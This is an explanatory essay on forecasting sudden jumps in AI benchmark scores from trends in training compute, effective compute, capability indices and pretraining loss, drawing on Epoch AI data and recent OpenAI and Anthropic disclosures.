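# Forecasting sudden benchmark jumps from trends in compute and base-model capability

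## What a sudden benchmark jump is and what it would mean to predict one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models and track progress. On many benchmarks, the best models solve almost nothing for a year or more, then solve most of the tasks within months. A clear example is OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems modelled on a US high-school mathematics competition. According to *Interpreting ECI*, a data page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) scores 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 7%, and o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) scores 73%. Scores therefore rose by 6 percentage points in the first fifteen months and by 66 in the next six.

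A sudden benchmark jump is a rise in a benchmark's best score far beyond its earlier trend. Predicting one depends on finding something measurable that changes first. The usual candidates are the computing power that goes into models and the quality of models at an early stage of their training.

### How developers train models, and what forecasters can measure

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and the result is called a base model. Of the later stages, reinforcement learning (RL) matters most for recent jumps. In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the later techniques mostly harness intelligence that pretraining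 has already produced. If he is right, measurements of a base model should give some information about what later training can get out of it.

Forecasts often use three quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next piece of text, so lower is better. A capability index is a single score estimated from many benchmarks.

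### Why steady progress can look sudden

The standard way to connect a model's ability with its score on a benchmark is a logistic curve:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The score is 50% when θ equals b. The slope a sets how steeply the score rises with ability, and it is large when a benchmark's problems are all about equally hard. Psychometricians use the same curve for exam questions. On multiple-choice tests, the curve's floor is the guessing rate, which is 25% with four options.

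Solving for ability gives a(θ − b) = ln(score/(1 − score)). The right-hand side is −2.2 at a score of 10% and +2.2 at 90%, so a model has to gain about 4.4/a units of ability to go from 10% to 90%. If ability grows by g units a year, this takes 4.4/(a·g) years and doesn't require any change in g.

The suddenness comes from what happens before. Climbing from 0.1% to 10% takes 4.7/a units, slightly more than the next eighty percentage points do. A small gain in ability at the midpoint adds about 25 times as many points as the same gain adds at a score of 1%. Someone who watches only the score sees a long flat stretch and then a cliff, while θ has moved in a straight line throughout. (The scoring rule can sharpen the cliff further, for instance when a long answer earns nothing unless every step is right.)

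All of this assumes that θ is something one can measure, which is less obvious than the formula makes it look.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

We can't observe a model's ability or a benchmark's difficulty directly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a way to estimate both from scores. A model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Although each definition depends on the other, the estimates can be solved for together if enough models have been scored on enough of the same benchmarks, because one set of abilities, difficulties and slopes then fits the whole table of scores best.

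Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, which left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted the logistic curve to these by least squares, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Predicted scores stay the same if a constant is added to every ability and difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes shrunk to match, so Ho and colleagues fixed one old benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch AI rescales the public index to make the numbers easier to read, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count.

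The fit uses no dates or compute figures, yet the estimated ability θ of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 of the paper's units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is the main evidence that steady growth in θ is a reasonable default, though the straightness depends on the logistic form, which sets the scale's intervals. A model's θ also predicts its individual scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The prediction errors tend to vary by developer. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken.

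The index is least reliable when scores are near the bottom or top of a benchmark's range, where a forecaster of jumps would most like to rely on it. When every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the data barely constrain b, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Scores near the top also give less precise estimates. In an illustration from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a 50% score on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath places a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a 95% score places it at 176, give or take 4.

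On OTIS Mock AIME, a curve drawn by hand through two of Epoch AI's data points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (7% at an index value of 130) and GPT-5 mini on its high setting (87% at 144), has a slope of about 0.32 per index point. Scores on this curve rise from 10% to 90% over about 14 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year, and at that rate the rise would take about a year. At the older trend of 6 points a year, it would take more than two years. The curve is only a rough guide, because the real data flatten near the top, where GPT-5 scores only 87% to 91%.

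### Three causes of a jump

A steep rise on one benchmark has at least three possible explanations. Ability may have grown at its usual pace but passed through the range where the benchmark's scores rise fastest. Inputs may have surged because a developer used far more training compute than expected from the trend or started from a much better base model. Or a technique that used to help little may have begun to work, in which case the rise is a method-driven jump.

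These causes leave different traces in the data. If capability is growing smoothly, the capability index stays on its trend line while the benchmark score rises sharply. A surge in inputs should appear as a break in the compute or loss trend, ideally before the break in scores. If a new method caused the jump, models that use it should score higher than models of the same date and similar scale that don't.

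Steady improvement in ability explains only a small part of the jump on OTIS Mock AIME. Six months at the old pace would have taken the frontier from 130 on the index in June 2024 to about 133, where the hand-drawn curve gives a score of 16%. DeepSeek-V3, which came out nine days after o1 without the new kind of training, scored 16%. But o1 reached 141 on the index, a rise of nearly eleven points, or close to two years' progress at the earlier rate. Because the curve is steep, that rise increased the benchmark score by 66 percentage points. However, OTIS Mock AIME is one of the benchmarks used to calculate the index, so o1's score there helped raise its index value.

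Those eleven points probably came from a method. o1 was among the first reasoning models, which are trained with RL to write out long working before they answer. These models are the main recent example of a jump driven by a method. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 22% on the same problems when it answered directly and 58% with a large allowance for working. But longer working also uses more computation at answer time, so this comparison also mixes the effect of a method with that of an input.

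That mixing is hard to avoid. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was one line for ordinary models and a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and was two to three times as steep. The report is cautious about the cause, because heavier RL, more computation at answer time and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This fits the idea that a method raises scores on the tasks developers train it on, although there was only about a year of earlier data to use in detecting a break.

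One reading, from a comment under the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, is that the surge in RL compute mattered more than the method. On this view, progress was fast while developers were scaling up RL compute from a low base, and it slowed once RL became a large expense that nobody could easily multiply again. The two readings agree about the past but imply different forecasts, because a one-time surge runs out, whereas a method that keeps improving results with extra compute does not.

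Whether something counts as an input or a method also depends on the stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity at OpenAI, measured on the company's own code, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. For someone forecasting the results of RL, this faster improvement is a change in an input. But new pretraining methods may well have caused it, and a plot of loss against release date can't show whether they did.

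### What a forecast could get right

A forecaster can correctly predict that a jump will come but be wrong about when it will come, which benchmarks it will affect, or how large it will be. Which benchmarks jump depends heavily on their difficulty. Between index values of 130 and 150, scores on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 7% to about 90%, while scores on FrontierMath's main tiers rose from 1% to about 25%. Scores on GSM8K's grade-school problems had little room to rise, since GPT-4 had already reached 92%.

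The size of a jump is hard to predict because, on the steep part of the curve, small errors in forecast ability become large errors in predicted score. Epoch AI extended its trend for reasoning models, using data downloaded on 1 September 2026, and published a range for future record-setting models. For a model released on 3 December 2026, the central value is 168.8, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. That interval is fairly narrow for a forecast of general ability, but on a benchmark with the slope of OTIS Mock AIME and a difficulty of 168.8, it covers scores from 24% to 88%.

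Epoch's range is a prediction in the strict sense because it gives a quantity and a date, so anyone can check it later. Most of what people know about past jumps is explanation found afterwards, and OTIS Mock AIME shows how different that can be from prediction. Ho and colleagues date the problem set to 19 December 2024, two days after o1's release. No forecaster could have watched the long flat stretch before the jump, which exists only because Epoch later ran old models on the new problems.

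A backtest falls between the two. The forecaster applies a method to old data and checks it against later results left out of the fit. Ho and colleagues ran one from September 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared, and a straight line fitted to the earlier frontier slightly underestimated the following year's results. They deliberately chose that date as the hardest for their method, which also shows how much a backtest can depend on already knowing where the break is. Epoch's two-line description has a similar weakness as a forecasting tool, because it sorts models by a label that meant little before the method it names had worked.

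Detecting a jump soon after it starts is easier than predicting one. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the speed of progress could be detected two to three months after it began, if noise was moderate and every model sped up. The same procedure raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration. On real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up starting around April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. This was some months before the first reasoning model came out, which makes it hard to attribute the whole speed-up to reasoning models.

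### The steps of a forecast

If smooth passage were the only cause of sudden jumps, a forecaster would need little more than the trend in θ and the benchmark's a and b. Forecasting a method-driven jump requires a longer chain of estimates.

The forecast starts with an input trend, such as the growth of training compute, and converts it into base-model quality, using loss or an index as a proxy. The forecaster then needs the method's viability threshold, the level of compute or base-model quality above which the method starts to give a useful gain. The predicted date is when the projected trend crosses that threshold, and the forecast's lead time is the time left until then. Errors in the threshold shift the predicted date. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a tenfold uncertainty about the threshold would mean about twenty months of uncertainty about when the jump happens.

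Base-model quality is not enough to forecast benchmark scores, however well one measures it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their index scores still rose over time, about half as fast as the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a large part of progress comes from what developers do after pretraining, and a forecast based on loss alone would miss it.

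The last estimate is the size of the jump, which consists of an initial step and a change in slope. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 index points above its line for other models. The reasoning-model line also rose faster by nearly 8 points a year, so after about seven months the steeper slope had added as much as the initial step.

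## Training compute as a forecasting input

Epoch AI's public data on training compute go back to well before 2010. But developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their best models, so outsiders mostly have to estimate it.

### Two ways to estimate it from outside

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, sets out two main methods. One counts operations. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. This forward pass produces the prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

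training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most later language models inherited, had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in the lookup tables that turn words into numbers, because using these tables takes almost no arithmetic. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token.

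The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. OpenAI said that training its image generator ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumes that the run used 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, and that utilisation was 30%. Training compute is then 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Utilisation is generally hard to estimate, and in a separate breakdown of compute growth Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models.

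Outsiders often lack the inputs for either method when a model is closed. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is based on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. The database labels such estimates "speculative", meaning that the 90% interval extends by a factor of 31 in each direction. For GPT-4, the interval is about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

When even secondhand reports are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute similar models needed to score as well. Using those estimates to predict benchmark scores would be circular, and Epoch AI tells users in its documentation to filter them out.

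### How fast compute has grown, and what could slow it

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fitted a trend to 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. Training compute grew 4.8-fold a year (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives the latest figure as fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

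The trend has forecast training compute fairly well, at least up to 2023. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and projected growth of four- to fivefold a year. That gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, against the estimated 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test, because the growth rate came partly from data after GPT-3. With only the earlier data, Epoch AI would have had to choose between 3.2-fold annual growth for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Those rates predict anywhere from 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The true value is probably within that range, but a ninefold range is wide for an input that forecasters often treat as easy to predict.

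Growth at this pace has depended partly on longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening indefinitely. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which Epoch AI says accounts for roughly a third of the growth in compute. At that rate, runs would reach a full year around 2029, and the group thinks much longer ones are unlikely. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that runs longer than about nine months already make poor economic sense, and estimated that runs will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). When Epoch AI recalculated the historical trend as if every run had lasted one year, growth was 3.2-fold a year.

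More chips could make up the difference for a while. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of them, their growth depends on total production. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth. *Trends in AI* forecasts that the current trends will continue through 2030.

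These differences in growth rate change the predicted date of a jump. If a method needs ten times the compute of today's largest run, the largest run will reach that level in about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year, 24 months if it grows 3.2-fold, and 30 months if it grows 2.5-fold.

### From compute to benchmark scores

The simplest way to forecast scores is to plot them against the logarithm of training compute and extend the line. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots scores against compute for two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP do no better than guessing, and some do worse because they misread the question format. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition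 problems, the slope is about 17 points, with much more scatter.

Fivefold annual growth in training compute is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, so these slopes imply gains of about 8 points a year on GPQA Diamond and 12 on MATH Level 5. The slopes are averages over a wide range of models, and any single benchmark will rise faster in the middle of its range. Even so, the top score on OTIS Mock AIME rose 66 points in six months when o1 arrived, while six months of ordinary compute growth at the MATH slope would add about 6.

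The fits also leave out most of what matters for forecasting jumps. Denain had no compute estimates for many of the top models, including o1, so the models behind the biggest recent jump aren't on the chart. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 also beat older ones that used the same compute. A single line through models of different ages therefore mixes the effects of compute and better methods, and extending it implicitly assumes that the two will keep growing together.

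Release date is a crude proxy for both compute and better methods, because methods improve over time whether or not anyone measures them. It tracks the average pace of progress well enough in quiet periods but, unlike compute, can't reflect a change in the resources developers put in. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods. Some predicted scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability and then converted it into a score.

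### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to put hardware and methods on one scale. It multiplies the operations a developer actually used, C, by an efficiency factor, A:

effective compute = C × A

If A is 3 relative to some base year, a model trained today is as good as one trained with that year's methods and three times as much compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls this kind of gain algorithmic progress, a term that covers better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms.

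Forecasters estimate A indirectly across the industry. They fit capability against compute for models from the base year, then use that fit to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a newer model. A is that amount divided by the compute the newer model used. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP performs like an older one would have at 6 × 10^25, A is 6. Economists estimate productivity similarly, as the part of growth that labour and capital don't account for.

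A residual includes the effects of whatever the measured inputs miss. If a developer spends heavily on RL but the compute figure covers only pretraining, the gain looks like a better algorithm, as does any gain from training aimed at the benchmark. Errors in C also distort A, so doubling the estimate of C halves the estimate of A. A may not even be a single number, since some improvements help large models far more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

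Estimates of how fast A grows therefore vary widely. Ho and colleagues, in the work that produced the capability index, put it at about sixfold a year. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. If methods supplied the remaining third, and compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, then A was only roughly doubling a year. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, guessed that new pretraining methods from 2026 contributed a further factor of about three.

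With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year under the low estimate and thirtyfold under the high one. It would reach a threshold a thousand times above today's level in three years under the low estimate and about two under the high one.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's pretraining loss curve in a post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the post put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Many used considerably less, and outside estimates had typically been too high.

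According to backslashN, a LessWrong reader of the post, Anthropic clarified on social media that the figure includes RL. If so, the missing compute did not simply go into a later stage of training.

Kaplan suggested that even a developer that put no limit on the speed of its own research might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it, but the size of the final training run would no longer reflect how much compute a developer used.

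Anthropic knows how much compute it used to train its own models, so this evidence is more reliable on that point than any outside estimate. But it is incomplete because it covers only "most" models, and Nesov notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could well be above 10^26. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the claim. Since June 2026 it has been asking legislators to lower the compute threshold for safety rules on large developers to 10^25, and frontier models trained with less than 10^26 support its argument.

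The claim about algorithms is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI, which still describes progress on its trends page as a story "dominated by scale". They disagree partly because they cover different periods. The two-thirds estimate covers a decade that ended in 2024, while Kaplan was writing about recent years. Overestimated compute may also explain some of the disagreement. Suppose outsiders had the right figure for 2023 and one four times too high for 2026. They would have attributed to compute a fourfold gain that came from better methods. Correcting that error over the three years would raise estimated algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.6 a year, for example from threefold to nearly fivefold annually.

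### What this does to a forecast

If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year from Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, the largest training run should use between 3 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used at most a thirtieth of that amount.

This doesn't strictly refute the trend, which describes the largest runs and doesn't imply that the largest models are the best. Some runs in the predicted range may be undisclosed, but the largest that Epoch AI had on record by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The inference from compute to capability fails more clearly. A forecaster who expected an ability to require 10^27 FLOP, and waited for a run of that size, could have seen the ability appear in a model trained with a tenth of that compute.

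Nesov, an outsider, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov worked out what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that, and arrived at a smaller model trained on about half as many chips. Nesov's estimate for the next, larger model, whose training Anthropic has delayed to January 2027, fell from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The old figures assumed 8-bit arithmetic and the new one 16-bit, so they aren't perfectly comparable. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold error equals about ten months of growth.

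That ten-month error cancels out if the forecaster estimated both the threshold and the trend from the same inflated compute figures and the inflation was constant. If the threshold comes from open-weight models with published compute and the trend comes from guesses about closed ones, the forecaster places the frontier too close to the threshold and predicts the jump ten months too early. Inflation that grows over time is worse because it makes the trend line too steep as well as too high.

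Working in effective compute removes some of this problem, because A absorbs the error in C and their product stays tied to observed capability. Forecasts still depend on how growth is divided between the two. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, with C growing fivefold and A doubling. If limits on run length cut the growth of C to 3.2-fold while A keeps doubling, progress in effective compute slows by about a fifth on a log scale. If C was instead doubling and A growing fivefold, the same proportional slowdown in C, also on a log scale, slows progress by only about 8%.

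Forecasts of the number of large models have a related weakness. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The first was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Even if the projection is accurate, it could be a poor guide to how many developers have models at the frontier of capability.

The compute trend also gave little warning of the most important recent change in the pace of capability gains. Epoch AI dates a speed-up in the capability index to April 2024, but a single growth rate fits the group's compute series from 2020 onwards.

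### Compute that a pretraining figure misses

RL compute was the input that surged in that period, but most public figures weren't designed to show it. Epoch AI's database records a model's pretraining compute in its main compute column and, where it can tell the two apart, puts later fine-tuning compute in a separate one. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training (RL and the other stages after pretraining) on a smaller model. A forecaster who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4.5 was more capable.

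Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when answering questions, which greatly improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on OTIS Mock AIME. The cost of that computation is part of the cost of running the model.

Company accounts include all of this spending but don't separate it by use, so a jump in the total could come from more RL, more experiments or more customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Better breakdowns are starting to appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates research, training and inference (running finished models) for five leading developers, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding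 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its own compute.

Research compute deserves a series of its own because it feeds the efficiency factor A. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. On those exponents, quadrupling research compute with the same labour makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are rough assumptions, but if the general shape is right, a shortage of chips would slow the growth of A as well as C, and a forecaster who projects the two separately would underestimate the damage.

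## Pretraining loss as a leading indicator

A developer can measure a base model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, often months before it releases a product built on that model. Measuring loss also avoids the guesswork about chips and utilisation that makes outside compute estimates unreliable. But until late 2026 the leading companies kept most of their loss figures private, so few forecasters could use them. OpenAI published its loss series in November 2026 and Anthropic published a loss curve in December, so outsiders can now check how much warning of past jumps these figures would have given.

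### What log-perplexity measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the last term in the average comes from the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after reading the first three words. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token | preceding text)

Reversing the logarithm converts a loss into the probability that the model gives the actual token. As a geometric average, this probability is 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

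Loss also measures compression. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. A million tokens of program code would fill about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91 nats per token and 137 at 0.76. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same task, and thinks anyone who wants to understand AI progress should track how quickly these compressors improve.

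Small differences in loss can matter a lot because most tokens are easy to predict. Even a weak model can predict a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name, and such tokens make up most of a program. Suppose one token in twenty is hard because predicting it takes some understanding of what the program is for. A new model that raises the probability of those tokens from 5% to 50% lowers the average loss by ln(10)/20, or 0.115, which is about three-quarters of the drop from 0.91 to 0.76.

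A model could get the same reduction by raising the probability it assigns to each actual token by about 12%, for instance by learning the programmers' naming habits. That might not raise benchmark scores, whereas better understanding probably would, but the average loss would be the same in both cases.

### Why loss might be a better guide than compute

Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, despite using less training compute. Ranking the two models by compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order. The paper attributes LLaMA-13B's performance to more training text and better filtering. LLaMA-13B trained on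 about a trillion tokens, so the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 8 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's total.

A base model's loss reflects effective compute, C × A, at least for pretraining, so nobody has to separate the contribution of hardware from that of better methods. Tenobrus, who works at the AI evaluation group METR but was speaking personally, makes a similar point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and a limit on compute alone would miss that.

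To forecast a benchmark jump this way, a forecaster has to get from planned compute to loss and then from loss to ability. Developers are good at predicting loss. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned run. The usual form is

L(C) = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and k and α come from the fit. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

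Predicting ability from loss is much harder. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website, quotes a speaker in a discussion of OpenAI's training work who names two defining features of the GPT models: developers can predict test loss, and lower test loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Forecasting jumps requires knowing specifically how that intelligence will improve. Kaplan also says that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is a more modest use than predicting which tasks it will be able to do.

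### The levels OpenAI linked to abilities

Pachocki's series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code. The company has tested models on its own code for years because outsiders have never had access to it, so the models can't have learned it from the public internet. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, people at OpenAI joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code).

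Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports the main values. The probabilities below follow from them.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the actual token | What Pachocki connects with it | When the connection was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | afterwards |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | afterwards |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | recent models | afterwards |
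| about 0.76 | 47% | new results in mathematics | afterwards |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further abilities, not specified | in advance |

Only the last row is a prediction. OpenAI already knew what the models in the other rows could do when Pachocki put them on the chart. The mathematics results arrived near 0.76, but the series doesn't show why they needed that level, or whether a model at 0.80 with better RL could have produced them too.

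Even the prediction is hard to score. Pachocki presents the range of 0.68 to 0.70 as an extrapolation and, as Aubard reports, does not know which abilities might appear there. Almost any impressive result from a model at 0.69 would therefore make the forecast look right. To make the forecast testable, someone would have to name tasks that models at 0.76 fail and say how many of them a model at 0.69 should solve.

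It is also unclear how much compute it would take to reach that range, because nobody knows L∞, the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's code. If L∞ were 0.3, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 15% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.65, the same reduction would remove almost two-thirds and could take an enormous amount of compute.

### What caused the break in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the loss series, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up at roughly four- to tenfold, depending on the fitting method. With so few models, a couple of points can change the slopes a lot.

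On the usual scaling curve, if effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the absolute yearly fall gets smaller. A sevenfold acceleration must therefore come from a surge in inputs, a change in methods or a fault in the measurement.

Before the break, however, loss fell unevenly. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to early 2026, then hardly moved for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 had little advantage over GPT-4 on this measure and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. So OpenAI's earlier pretraining stall may need more explanation than its speedup in 2026.

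gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation along these lines and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. The problems were solved by around March 2026 with a base model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then scale up quickly because it already had the chips. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large training run of three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but considers it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

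Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. According to Techkoll, METR updated its analysis in December to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company whose loss had kept falling would have less catching up to do. But a delay at OpenAI can't explain Anthropic's apparent speedup, so there may also have been an industry-wide improvement. The two companies measured loss on different text, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not their levels.

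GPT-4.5 complicates gw's account. OpenAI released this unusually large model in February 2025, in the middle of the two years when it supposedly failed to scale up, and the model's loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So OpenAI did scale up once in that period. Someone tracking the lowest loss so far, rather than the loss of each new release, would have seen a drop a year before the break in METR's fit.

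The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. At the rate since February 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. If the recent fall was mostly catching up, the average rate since GPT-4 might be a better guide. The fall from 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in November 2026 averages 0.04 a year, and at that pace the same step would take about twenty months. At the rate of the slow period, it would take more than three years. Raschka would like to see the series plotted against training compute. That would help because a surge in compute would look quite different from a sudden gain in efficiency.

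### Whether the break is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One of his criticisms is that OpenAI tested its models only on code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so a newer model could predict code much better without improving as much at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve but accepts that it's possible, and points out that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

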